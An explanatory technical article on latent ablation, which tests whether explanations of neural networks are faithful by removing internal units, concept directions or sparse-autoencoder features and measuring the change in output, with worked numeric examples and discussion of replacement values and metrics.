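# Latent ablation as a test of explanations of neural networks

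## What is being tested when part of a network is removed?

Latent ablation is a method for testing explanations of neural networks. A neural network computes its output in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Training sets the weights that govern these steps, often many millions of them, and nobody can tell by reading the weights why the network labeled a given photograph "zebra". Researchers have therefore built methods that attribute an output to particular pixels or to a group of internal units. To test such an explanation, the experimenter removes the internal units named in the explanation, runs the rest of the network, and measures how much the output changes.

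It helps to cut the network in two. Write x for the input, y for the output, and

y = f(g(x)).

The earlier layers, g, turn the input x into an internal representation h = g(x), whose entries are the network's activations at that point. The later layers, f, turn h into the output y. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) uses the same letters, but other papers swap them. In an image classifier, x is a grid of pixel values and y is a list of scores, one per class. In a language model, x is a stretch of text and y gives a probability for every possible next word. Latent ablation keeps x fixed, changes h to some h′, and compares f(h′) with f(h), whereas a test that deletes pixels or words changes x and runs the whole network again.

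### Explanations, convincing and faithful

An explanation of a neural network is a claim about what produced its output. The most familiar kind is the heatmap, which gives every pixel or word an attribution score and colours those with high scores. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with a handwritten 3. A good heatmap marks the horizontal bar in the middle and the gap on the left where an 8 would have a stroke. A map that coloured in the whole digit would look neat but wouldn't explain the output, because it wouldn't show which parts separate a 3 from an 8 or a 9.

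Heatmaps show where the important information in an image is, but not what it is. In *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) obtained a heatmap for a photograph of a Northern Flicker, a kind of woodpecker. It highlighted the bird's head, especially the black eye and a red stripe, but did not show whether colour or shape mattered, or how much the feathers contributed. Their own method instead ranks the network's internal components, and a dotted texture ranked highest. Fel (2024), in *Sparks of Explainability*, a doctoral thesis on vision models, reports that heatmaps were enough for real users to spot a bias in simple settings but helped them little in complex ones.

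Explanations can also be written as text. A language model may write out reasons for its own answer, or a separate program may write them. Text can also label a single component, as in *SAGE* (2025), a system that describes components of language models in words. Such a label can correctly describe what activates a component even if the output never depends on that component.

Any of these may convince people and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it matches the model's actual computation. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a reason, and believes the model used that reason. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case, because the judge acts on it.

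Jacovi and Goldberg use another invented case to show why user studies can't establish whether an explanation is faithful. Suppose that a heatmap over a text highlights random content words whenever the model is right, and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this heatmap than without it, because the highlighted punctuation would look silly and make them distrust the wrong answers. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that measurements of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because anyone able to tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model.

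The opposite mistake is to reject an explanation because it looks odd. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found that the players' jerseys mattered more than the ball when an image classifier labelled a picture "basketball". They then checked 50 of the training images and found a jersey in 48. A grader who compared this explanation with a box drawn around the ball would have marked it down. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, make the same criticism of boxes drawn by people. If a classifier recognises a car partly by the road beneath it, an explanation that points to the road scores lower even though it is correct.

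Plausibility and faithfulness may still go together in some cases. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between them on two datasets, for explanations written by language models. The paper cautions that its sample was small, and it used a language model, GPT-4o, to judge plausibility. Such a correlation wouldn't justify using one property as a measure of the other.

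The deeper difficulty is that there is no ground truth to check an explanation against. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying VXAI*, reviewed 362 publications on automatic evaluation of explanations and sorted their measures into 41 groups. They note that a ground truth would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which people lack. Kumar and Ahuja define faithfulness without a ground truth, using a function they call a surrogate, which tries to compute the model's output from the explanation alone. If the surrogate reproduces the output on every input, the explanation is completely faithful, and the size of its errors measures how far the explanation falls short. But a heatmap doesn't come with such a function, and removal tests became popular partly because they don't need one.

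### The parts of h

The parts an experimenter can remove depend on how they divide up h. The simplest unit is the neuron, a single entry of h. Image networks often arrange neurons into channels. Each channel applies one learned filter at every position in the picture, so it can respond to fur wherever fur appears. Achtibat and colleagues find, for example, that channel 274 in a late layer of the classifier VGG-16 matters most to the output "dog" on patches of fur.

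Neurons and channels can be found without extra training, but a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and ablating it removes all of them together. Researchers therefore look for better directions in the space of activations. If h has 2,000 entries, it is a point in a 2,000-dimensional space, and a neuron is a direction along one of the axes. A concept vector can point in whatever direction the concept requires. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) describes how to make one by hand. For the concept of stripes, a researcher collects images of stripes and some random images, records h for each, trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets, and takes the vector perpendicular to the boundary. The drawback is that the researcher must think of the concept beforehand.

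Matrix factorisation finds directions without that help. Stack the activations for many images as the rows of a matrix A, and look for two smaller matrices such that A ≈ UVᵀ, where the columns of V are the directions and U records how much of each direction every image contains. The set of directions is a dictionary. Fel and colleagues show that several well-known methods solve this one problem under different constraints:

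| Method | Constraint | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| K-means clustering | each activation gets exactly one direction | no mixtures of concepts |
| Principal component analysis | directions stand at right angles | best reconstruction, but unstable directions |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation | no negative numbers | activations become sums of parts |

On a late layer of the image classifier ResNet50, Fel and colleagues measured relative reconstruction errors of 0.54 for principal components, 0.57 for the non-negative method and 0.66 for clustering, so all three dictionaries did not capture a good deal of each activation.

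Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) take the same idea to much larger dictionaries, and in recent work on language models they supply many of the latents that researchers ablate. An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite h as

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ + b + ε.

Each vᵢ is a feature, a direction fixed by training. The number aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present in the activation h, b is a constant vector, and ε is the reconstruction error. The SAE computes the aᵢ from h with one layer of weights followed by a function that keeps them non-negative. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) sets out the common form, in which training minimises the squared length of ε plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the aᵢ. The penalty drives most of the aᵢ to zero, which makes the autoencoder sparse.

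*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) gives a made-up example: for the last word of "Sally threw the ball to me", an SAE might split the activation into a feature for personal pronouns, one for indirect objects and one for playing sports. Real dictionaries contain far more features. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks, Rager and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, and gave each SAE 64 times as many features as h has entries. Crowdworkers rated the features as significantly easier to interpret than neurons, in line with the earlier findings of *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). The error term still accounted for between 1% and 15% of the variance in the activations.

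With the equation in hand, it is easy to say what removing a feature amounts to. Subtract aᵢvᵢ from h and leave everything else, including ε, where it was. The effect is then

f(h − aᵢvᵢ) − f(h),

which is, in this section's letters, how *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) defines it for a vision model. The formula covers zeroing a neuron too, if vᵢ is one of the axes. What it measures is how much the later layers depend on that component when they process that particular input.

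### Why removal should reveal anything

Every removal test rests on the expectation that, if an explanation is faithful, removing the parts it identifies as important should change the output more than removing any others. Almost any damage to a network or its input will change the output somewhat, so the experimenter also needs to remove the same number of randomly chosen parts as a control.

Removing a component directly tests whether an output depends on it. High activity doesn't prove that the component is used. *Revealing Hidden Context Bias in Segmentation and Object Detection through Concept-specific Explanations* (2022) gives the example of a picture of a horse and rider. The strongest activations may come from the rider when the question is about the horse, or later layers may not use them at all.

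Jacovi and Goldberg point out that tests of this kind assume that different parts of a network contribute independently of one another. They don't endorse this assumption, which holds only in special cases. One such case is when f is only the network's final linear layer, so that the score for a class is w·h plus a constant, where w is a fixed list of weights. Removing feature i then lowers the score by exactly aᵢ(w·vᵢ), regardless of which other features have already been removed. Fel and colleagues prove that in this setting several standard ways of scoring concepts achieve the best possible results on removal tests. When f contains more layers, the effect of removing one component can depend on which others have been removed. For example, two components may each compensate for the loss of the other, so that removing either one alone changes nothing.

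Experimenters usually remove many parts in sequence. For a deletion curve, they rank the parts by the explanation's scores, remove them one at a time from the highest score down until none are left, and plot the model's output for the class in question against the fraction removed. For an insertion curve, they start from an empty or blurred input and restore the parts in order of importance. They usually summarise each curve by the area under it (AUC). If the explanation is good, the output falls early under deletion and recovers early under insertion, so a low deletion AUC and a high insertion AUC count in its favour.

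In an invented example, a classifier gives a picture divided into four regions a probability of 0.9 for "goldfish". One explanation ranks the regions so that removing them in that order lowers the probability to 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. If straight lines join the points, the area under the curve is about 0.26. Another explanation ranks them so that the probability falls to 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, which gives an area of about 0.64. Both curves start at 0.9 and end at 0, so the areas differ only because the regions are removed in a different order.

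Conventions differ between papers, so comparing their numbers can be misleading. Samek and colleagues measure the area over the curve, where larger is better. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) includes a test that removes the least relevant pixels first, so a higher curve is better. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stopped early, after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of the pixels. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) points out that deletion starts from the real image and stays close to it for the first steps, whereas insertion starts from an arbitrary blank far from any real image and tends to reward explanations that spread their scores widely.

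### From pixels to dictionaries

The first tests used handwritten digits. In 2015, *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* flipped pixels in order of their relevance scores and tracked the classifier's output. When it flipped the pixels scored as evidence against an 8 in images of a 3, the classifier labelled some of the partly altered digits as 8. Samek and colleagues extended pixel flipping to colour photographs. They replaced squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random values, starting with the most relevant squares, on 5,040 images from each of three collections, and compared every heatmap method with a random order. On one collection, heatmaps made from simple gradients did worse than the random order.

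Petsiuk and colleagues named the deletion and insertion metrics and gave them their present form in 2018. They reasoned that removing the cause of an output should change the output. They also saw that the method of removal matters, since a classifier may classify an oval patch restored to a plain grey canvas as a balloon.

A year later, Ghorbani and colleagues applied the test to concepts instead of pixels. Their method, ACE, cuts the images of a class into segments, groups segments with similar activations into concepts, and ranks the concepts by importance. They removed concepts from 1,000 validation images, starting with the most important. After they removed the top five, the classifier got more than 80% of the images it had previously classified correctly wrong. For comparison, they also removed concepts in random and reverse order. They used the network's activations to find the concepts,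 but they still removed them from the image itself, by painting over the segments in grey.

Later work removed parts of the network's internal activations instead of parts of the input. *CRAFT* (2022) finds concepts by non-negative factorisation. To draw its deletion curves, it sets the concepts' coefficients to zero, rebuilds the activation and runs the later layers on the result. Achtibat and colleagues suppressed whole channels to test whether a classifier relied on a cue that it should have ignored. Marks and colleagues removed SAE features that a person had judged irrelevant to the task. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses both input and internal removal on an aircraft classifier. It blurs the image patch where a feature is most active, with a random patch as the control, and separately suppresses the feature itself. Blurring tests whether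 that region matters to the classifier, but it also removes everything else visible in the patch along with the feature.

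## How is a latent ablation test carried out?

A latent ablation test starts from a network, a layer at which to cut it, a set of latents at that layer, and an explanation that gives each latent an attribution score. The procedure has seven steps:

1. Run the earlier layers on an input x to obtain h = g(x), and express h in terms of the latents.
2. Rank the latents by attribution score, highest first.
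3. Remove the highest-ranked latent, run the later layers f on what remains, and record the output.
4. Remove the next latent too, without putting the previous one back, and record the output again. Carry on down the ranking.
5. Plot the recorded outputs against the number of latents removed, and compute the AUC.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with the latents in random order, and preferably in reverse order as well.
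7. Do all of this for many inputs and average the results.

Removing a latent usually means setting it to zero, though an average or a value from another input can serve instead.

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, ran a test of this kind on CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into vectors and scores how well a picture fits a text by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. They trained an SAE with 30,000 latents on the output of the last block of CLIP's image encoder, with at most 64 latents active on any one picture. They took 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 100 classes. For each photograph, they ranked the latents by their effect on the match with the class name, set the top ten to zero one after another, and recorded the match at each step. For insertion, they began with every latent at zero.

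They compared six orderings, one of them random, which required 300,000 evaluations for deletion alone. Each evaluation takes little compute, because the layers before the cut need to run only once per photograph and the layers after it do little more than a normalisation and a matrix multiplication. To estimate the uncertainty, they split the photographs into nine subsets and computed the AUC on each. The standard errors were about 0.01, for AUCs between 10 and 30.

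For the random order, Dreyer and colleagues shuffled only the active latents, because zeroing an inactive latent changes nothing. A latent drawn at random from this dictionary has at most a 0.2% chance of being active on a given photograph, so a control drawn that way would give an almost flat curve, and nearly any explanation would beat it. The aircraft study described earlier, *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, compared each chosen feature with one picked at random from a dictionary of 8,192, and the random features had an average effect of 0.000 on the class score. If most of them were inactive, that control was very easy to beat.

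Some explanations name a set of latents without ranking them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the summed contributions of a whole set from a language model's activation and does the same with a random set of equal size. One of its selection methods yielded 30 features, but it tested only the top 16 to keep the sets the same size.

Some latents cause the opposite problem because they are active on almost every input. *FaCT* (2025), which traces the outputs of image classifiers to concepts, includes a second version of its deletion test at early layers that keeps a few "always-on" concepts in place. The scores being tested still produced the sharpest drop, so those few concepts did not account for the result.

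### A worked example

In a simple example, a layer has four latents whose activations on some input are 3, 2, 1 and 4. The later layers multiply these activations by the weights 2, 1, 1 and 0 and add up the results, so the output is 6 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 9. The fourth latent has the highest activation but doesn't affect the output, because its weight is 0.

One explanation ranks the latents by their contributions to the output (6, 2, 1, 0). Another ranks them by activation, which puts the fourth latent first.

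| Order of removal | Output after 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 removals | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| By contribution | 9, 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.24 |
| By activation | 9, 9, 3, 1, 0 | 0.49 |
| Random (average) | 9, 6.75, 4.5, 2.25, 0 | 0.50 |
| By contribution, reversed | 9, 9, 8, 6, 0 | 0.76 |

Dividing every output by 9 makes each curve start at 1. Straight lines join the points, and the four removals span a total width of 1. For the ranking by contribution, the area under the curve is ¼ × (½ × 1 + 0.33 + 0.11 + 0 + 0) = 0.24. In a random order, each step removes a quarter of the total on average, so the mean curve is a straight line with an area of 0.50 under it.

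Ranking by activation gives a score of 0.49, barely better than chance. It puts the three latents that matter in the right order, but the first latent it removes has no effect on the output. Something similar seems to happen in real models. Dreyer and colleagues found that the curves behaved oddly at the first step when they ranked latents by activation in the two largest CLIP models they tested. They suggest that some highly active latents contribute nothing to the output or even work against it.

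Stopping early can change the result. If the experimenter stops after two removals and averages the curve up to that point, the ranking by contribution scores 0.44, a random order 0.75 and the ranking by activation 0.83. The ranking by activation, which was level with chance over the full curve, is now clearly worse than chance. Tests on SAEs nearly always stop early, as Dreyer and colleagues did after ten latents out of a possible 64, so their AUCs mostly reflect whether the top of the ranking is right.

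In this example, insertion adds no information beyond the deletion curve. Restoring the latents by contribution gives 0, 6, 8, 9, 9, which is 9 minus the deletion curve at every step, and the area is 0.76. *Decompose the model* (2024), a study of image classifiers, uses the insertion AUC minus the deletion AUC as its overall score. Here that score would be 0.53 for the ranking by contribution and 0.03 for the ranking by activation, but both can be worked out from the deletion AUC alone. The two curves provide separate evidence only when latents interact, because insertion tests the top latents with all the others absent, while deletion tests them with the others present. In CLIP, one ordering that did about as well as the best under deletion often did worse under insertion.

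An AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an explanation that gave the four latents scores of 100, 2, 1 and 0 would get the same AUC as the true contributions. Fel describes a measure that takes the sizes of the scores into account. The experimenter removes random sets of concepts and computes the correlation between the model's output and the importance the explanation assigned to the removed concepts. Over all sixteen sets in the example, the drop in output has a correlation of 1 with the summed contributions and 0.66 with the summed activations.

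### Removing a latent from a sparse autoencoder

The experimenter can overwrite a neuron directly, but has to ablate an SAE latent through the autoencoder, by encoding h to get the coefficients a₁, …, aₘ, setting aᵢ to zero, and decoding. Decoding returns only an approximation of h, so the new activation lacks the reconstruction error ε as well as aᵢvᵢ, the term the experimenter meant to remove. The change in output combines the effects of removing both.

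Suppose that in the example above the network's real output is 10, because ε contributes 1 that the four latents do not account for. If we encode, set the third latent to zero and decode, the output is 8. This is 2 less than the original 10, so the third latent appears to contribute 2, twice its true contribution. The fourth latent, which does nothing, would appear to contribute 1.

One remedy is to put the error back. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) gives this as a recipe: encode the activation, store the difference between the original and its reconstruction, set the chosen feature to zero, decode, and add the stored difference. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026), which edits networks that control robots, writes the same operation in one line:

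h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z),

where z is the list of coefficients, z′ is the edited list and Dec is the decoder. Everything except the edited features cancels, so for a single feature this is the subtraction of aᵢvᵢ described earlier.

The alternative is to leave the error out on both sides. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, decode once with every feature in place and once with one feature at zero, run the later layers on both, and subtract:

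effect = f(Dec(z′)) − f(Dec(z)).

The aircraft study also compared its feature removals with an encode-decode run with nothing removed. Its SAE reproduced 99.78% of the variance in the activations, so the correction for reconstruction error was probably small. With an SAE that reproduces less of the variance, the correction could be larger than the effect of any single latent.

If the later layers are linear, both remedies give the same answer. Otherwise they measure the same removal under different conditions. With the error restored, the later layers start from the activation they receive in ordinary use, so the result describes the model as it normally runs. However, ε may contain traces of the concept the experimenter is trying to remove, and those traces remain. The deletion curve also need not reach zero, since b + ε remains after all the latents have been removed. The reconstruction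 baseline removes those traces from both runs, but its result describes a model running on the autoencoder's output. Running this baseline is useful whichever remedy is chosen, because a large gap between f(h) and f(Dec(z)) would show that the dictionary leaves out something the output depends on.

### One position or every position

So far h has been a single vector, but most networks have many at each layer, one for every patch of an image or every word in a text. A latent has a separate activation at each of these positions, so the experimenter has to decide at which positions to remove it.

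The aircraft classifier has a 7 × 7 grid of positions at the layer under study. Zeroing a feature only at the position where it was most active lowered the score of the correct class by an average of 0.007, over eight features with 50 examples each. Zeroing the same features at all 49 positions lowered it by an average of 0.098, fourteen times as much. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* removes features at every position, which in the image encoder DINOv2 means 256 patches and one vector for the whole image.

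The question is harder for language models, because they predict the next word from the final position but can use information from earlier positions. An experimenter who removes a latent only at the final position will find no effect if it was active only earlier. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) reports 548 cases in which zeroing a single latent had a non-negligible effect. In 213 of them, the latent was never active at the final position.

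Where the experimenter removes the feature should depend on the explanation. If the explanation is that a feature on one particular word produced the output, the experimenter should remove it on that word. If the explanation is only that the model relied on the feature, the experimenter should remove it everywhere, because a null result from a single position proves little.

### Rankings for one input and averaged rankings

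An explanation may rank latents separately for each input or give one ranking for a whole class. A second input to the four-latent network has activations 0, 3, 1 and 4, which contribute 0, 3, 1 and 0 to an output of 4. Averaged over both inputs, the contributions are 3, 2.5, 1 and 0, so the averaged ranking places the first latent highest. That latent is inactive on the second input, so the curve runs 4, 4, 1, 0, 0, with an AUC of 0.44. The input's own ranking would give 4, 1, 0, 0, 0 and an AUC of 0.19.

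Some loss from averaging is therefore expected, and it does not mean that the averaged explanation is false, because that explanation is about the class and one input can be an exception. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports such a loss for SHAP, a method that estimates a part's contribution across many combinations of parts. Scores computed for each example predicted the effects of intervening on SAE features better than scores averaged over the dataset.

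The choice of photographs to average over also matters. Dreyer and colleagues averaged the scores over the 50 photographs of a class and applied the resulting ranking to all of them. When they instead averaged over 500 photographs chosen at random, regardless of class, every method that depended on the reference photographs did much worse. A latent that matters for "goldfish" will hardly stand out in an average over photographs that mostly show other things.

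Averaging across prompts can also hide effects that cancel each other out. Hoang and colleagues removed the same features from many prompts in the language model Gemma-2-2B and compared the resulting changes in its word scores. Few features changed the scores in the same direction across prompts. The effects varied most for features that helped with tasks such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt, where the right answer changes every time. Such a feature may raise a given word's score on one prompt and lower it on another, so its average effect on that word could be close to zero even though the model depends on it throughout.

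### Which output to record

A classifier's last layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Experimenters can record either the logits or the probabilities, and the resulting curves may look very different.

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, with logits of 12 and 4. The probability of the first class is 0.9997. If an ablation lowers its logit from 12 to 9, the probability is still 0.993, so a curve of probabilities would look almost flat. For this reason, some studies record the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the others. If the first class is correct, the margin falls from 8 to 5. If the ablation instead lowered both logits by 3, neither the probability nor the margin would change.

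Both cases occur among the aircraft features. Removing a feature that responds to areas near the wings and engines of the Boeing 747 lowered the correct class's logit by 0.237 and the margin by 0.352, so it also raised the best competing score by 0.115. Removing a feature for the windows of commercial airliners lowered the logit by 0.074 but the margin by only 0.016, because the competing score fell as well, as one would expect if the windows are evidence for several kinds of airliner. The window feature therefore had about a third of the Boeing 747 feature's importance when measured by the logit, but only about a twentieth when measured by the margin.

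Accuracy and label flips are coarser still. They count how often the predicted class is right, or how often it changes, so they don't register damage that leaves the top class unchanged. Ablating each of the eight aircraft features changed no predictions, so an experimenter who recorded only flips would have concluded that the features did nothing, though most had some effect on the logits. But accuracy is easy to interpret, and it isn't affected by shifts in logits that don't change the decision. *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge* (2024) tracks both the class score and the accuracy as it adds or removes ranked concepts, and *FaCT* also includes both.

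Removing a latent can raise CLIP's cosine between a picture and a text even when the latent has nothing to do with the text. Suppose the picture's vector extends 3 units in the direction of the text and 4 units at right angles to it. Its length is 5, so the cosine is 3/5 = 0.6. Removing a latent that supplies the 4 units raises the cosine to 1. A good explanation has to predict this, and the attribution score that Dreyer and colleagues derive from the gradient does. Apart from a positive scaling factor, the score equals the latent's cosine with the text minus the current cosine times the latent's cosine with the picture's vector. For this latent that is 0 − 0.6 × 0.8 = −0.48, which is negative, so the score correctly ranks it at the bottom.

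When a network has no classes, or the question is not about a class, experimenters record something else. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* uses every number the image encoder returns. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* records only how much the features in the next layer change. The robot study records what the robot does afterward.

### Activation function, perturbation and output difference

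All these choices fit into a scheme by Li, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations*. They describe a test by three functions. The activation function a(h) states how strongly a concept is present in an activation, and a positive value means that it is active. The perturbation ξ(h, a) changes the activation so as to act on that concept. The output difference δ compares the outputs before and after. With the later layers written as f, the faithfulness score of a concept is

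γ(a, ξ, δ) = average over h of δ( f(h), f(ξ(h, a)) ).

In practice they give more weight to the words on which the concept is more active.

The scheme's main benefit is that it states what removing a concept should mean when the concept is not a neuron. Li and colleagues define ablation as the smallest change to h that brings the concept's activation to zero. In symbols, ξ(h, a) is the h′ that minimises ‖h′ − h‖² subject to a(h′) = 0. If a concept vector v defines the activation as a(h) = v·h, the solution is

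h′ = h − (v·h / v·v) v.

For h = (5, 5) and v = (0.6, 0.8), v·h is 7 and v·v is 1, so subtracting 7v from h gives h′ = (0.8, −0.6), which is at right angles to v. The activation of an SAE latent is w·h + c if that is positive and zero otherwise, where w and c are the latent's encoder weights and bias. An inactive latent needs no change. For an active one, subtracting (w·h + c)/(w·w) times w from h brings the activation to zero.

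The smallest-change rule moves h along the encoder's vector w, whereas subtracting aᵢvᵢ moves it along the decoder's vector vᵢ. Subtracting aᵢvᵢ and encoding the result again would give an activation of aᵢ(1 − w·vᵢ), which is a fifth of the original activation when w·vᵢ = 0.8. The two methods give the same result if the encoder and decoder use the same vector of length 1. Otherwise, there is a case for either method, because subtracting aᵢvᵢ removes what the feature adds to h, while the smallest-change rule removes what makes the encoder detect the feature.

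Li and colleagues also tried a second perturbation, a tiny nudge in the direction that raises the concept's activation fastest. They combined the two perturbations with four output differences: the change in the training loss, the divergence between the two sets of word probabilities, the change in the predicted word's logit, and the change in the correct word's logit. They left out one of the eight combinations, the nudge with the divergence, because it was too slow. They applied the other seven to 100 neurons and 100 SAE features in the small language model Pythia-70M, using ten batches of text totaling 327,680 tokens (words or pieces of words).

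Six of the seven combinations of perturbation and output difference gave consistent scores from one batch to another. The exception, the nudge measured by the loss, fell below the required 0.9 on a standard coefficient of consistency. The combinations agreed with each other only moderately, with rank correlations of about 0.5 on average, and did not rank the same latents highest. Agreement was closer between combinations that shared a perturbation or an output difference. Two studies that both claim to measure faithfulness by ablation may therefore rank the same latents quite differently if one records the loss and the other a logit.

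### Removing a concept direction by degrees

*Visual-TCAV* (De Santis, Campi and colleagues, 2024) applies deletion and insertion to concepts that a person defined with example pictures, such as "striped" for the class "zebra". It removes one concept gradually instead of many in sequence.

They first build the concept vector p. It is the average activation for pictures of the concept minus the average for random pictures, with one number per channel. At each position of the test picture, they compute how far the activation F extends along this vector,

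α = F·p / ‖p‖²,

and they compute the average of the same quantity, β, over all positions in the random pictures. Only the excess counts as the concept, so the part to remove is D = max(α − β, 0) p. If α is 5 and β is 2, full removal takes away 3p and leaves 2p, about as much as a random picture would have. Positions with less than the average stay as they are.

The deletion path is F − tD, with t going from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At each step, the experimenters run the later layers on the altered activations and record the logit of the class. If a layer can't produce negative activations, they set any negative results to zero. They tested 49 concept-class pairs in four networks, with 200 pictures per pair, and checked whether the concepts their method rated most important had the lowest deletion AUCs.

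They mostly did. In the classifier ResNet50V2, the average deletion AUCs of the concepts ranked first, second and third were 14.23, 18.37 and 18.87. The rank correlation between importance and AUC, computed within each class and then averaged, was 1.00 in three networks and 0.75 in the fourth. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem because there were only two or three concepts to rank. With two concepts, a random ranking would achieve a perfect correlation half the time.

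De Santis and colleagues point out that their insertion path is the deletion path run backwards. They measure the insertion AUC from the logit that remains after full removal, so it always equals the deletion AUC minus that logit. For the top concept in ResNet50V2, the deletion AUC was 14.23 and the insertion AUC was 4.23, so full removal left an average logit of 10.00. The same subtraction gives 17.88 and 18.85 for the concepts ranked second and third.

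The areas are in raw logits, so an area of 14 in one network can't be compared with one of 10 in another whose logits are generally lower. The test also doesn't compare a concept with a random direction of similar size, so it doesn't show how much of the drop comes from removing that much activation in any direction. If only linear steps follow the cut, the logit falls in a straight line as t increases, apart from the effect of setting negative values to zero, so the eleven runs give no more information than the first and last.

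## What should take the place of the removed component?

When an experimenter sets a latent to zero, the later layers still receive that zero as input, and it may not be harmless. Suppose the four latents in the earlier network have activations 3, 2, 1 and 4, and their average activations over the dataset are 3, 1, 0 and 2. The experimenter could replace the zero with the latent's average, or with its value on another input, such as the earlier one with activations 0, 3, 1 and 4.

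| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Average activation | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output, zero | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output, average | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Drop in output, other input's value | 6 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

Zeroing makes latent 1 the most important of the four. Mean replacement makes it irrelevant, because on this input it is already at its average. With values from the other input, latent 2 appears to reduce the output, because its value is higher on that input.

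Switching from zeroing to mean replacement also changes the deletion score, even though the network and the explanation stay the same. Under zeroing, the ranking by contribution had an AUC of 0.24, against 0.50 for a random order. Under mean replacement, the same ranking gives outputs of 9, 9, 8, 7 and 7. Dividing by 9 as before gives an AUC of 0.89, which is also the score for a random order, so the explanation no longer beats chance.

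Both results are valid. Zeroing measures the effect of a latent's whole activation, while mean replacement measures only the effect of its deviation from the mean. A latent that was 3 on every input would add 6 units to the output but carry no information about the input.

### Zero, the mean and another input's value

Zeroing a component assumes that later layers respond to zero as they would to an output that carries no information. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), a study of language models, makes the standard objection that zero is arbitrary and there is no reason to expect it to be neutral. Networks trained with dropout, a technique that zeroes random activations during training, are an exception. But Li and Janson point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) that retraining a network with dropout changes the network being explained. It also encourages many components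 to perform the same function, which makes behaviour harder to localise.

Zero is easier to justify as a neutral value for SAE latents, because most of them are inactive on most inputs. A latent with an activation of 5 on 0.2% of inputs and 0 on the rest has a mean of 0.01, so replacing its activation with zero is almost the same as replacing it with the mean. The two methods differ more for latents that are active on nearly every input, and for neurons and larger components, which often have means well away from zero.

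Mean replacement assumes that a component's usual value is uninformative. Attention heads are the units of a language model that move information from one word position to another. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) writes a head's output as an average μ plus a deviation δ(x) that depends on the input. Zeroing the output removes both, whereas mean replacement removes only δ(x).

If the later layers are linear, we can work out how much this matters. Suppose a latent has weight w, and its activation has mean μ and variance σ² over the dataset. The average squared change in output is

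- w²(σ² + μ²) if we zero the latent,
- 2w²σ² if we use its value on a randomly chosen other input,
- w²σ² if we use its mean.

For latent 1, with w = 2, μ = 3 and an assumed standard deviation of 1.5, these come to 45 for zeroing, 18 for random replacement and 9 for mean replacement. Zeroing adds a term for the mean, and random replacement doubles the variance because the borrowed value also varies.

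The mean also depends on what the experimenter averages over. Li and Janson computed a separate mean for each word position, which caused a problem because their prompts had different lengths. If only one prompt in the collection reaches the last position, the mean there is that prompt's own activation, so the replacement keeps the information it should remove. They pooled the later positions to avoid this.

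A value from another input has the advantage that the component actually produces it. Many studies take this value from a matched prompt. For "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the small language model GPT-2 completes with "John", the matched prompt has the same words but different, randomly chosen names. Its activations preserve information about the grammar and setting, but not the original names. But researchers have to construct such pairs for every task, and this is very difficult for some tasks. For example, "Paris is not a city in the country of" has one more word than "Paris is a city in the country of", so from that word on, each position would receive an activation computed for a different word.

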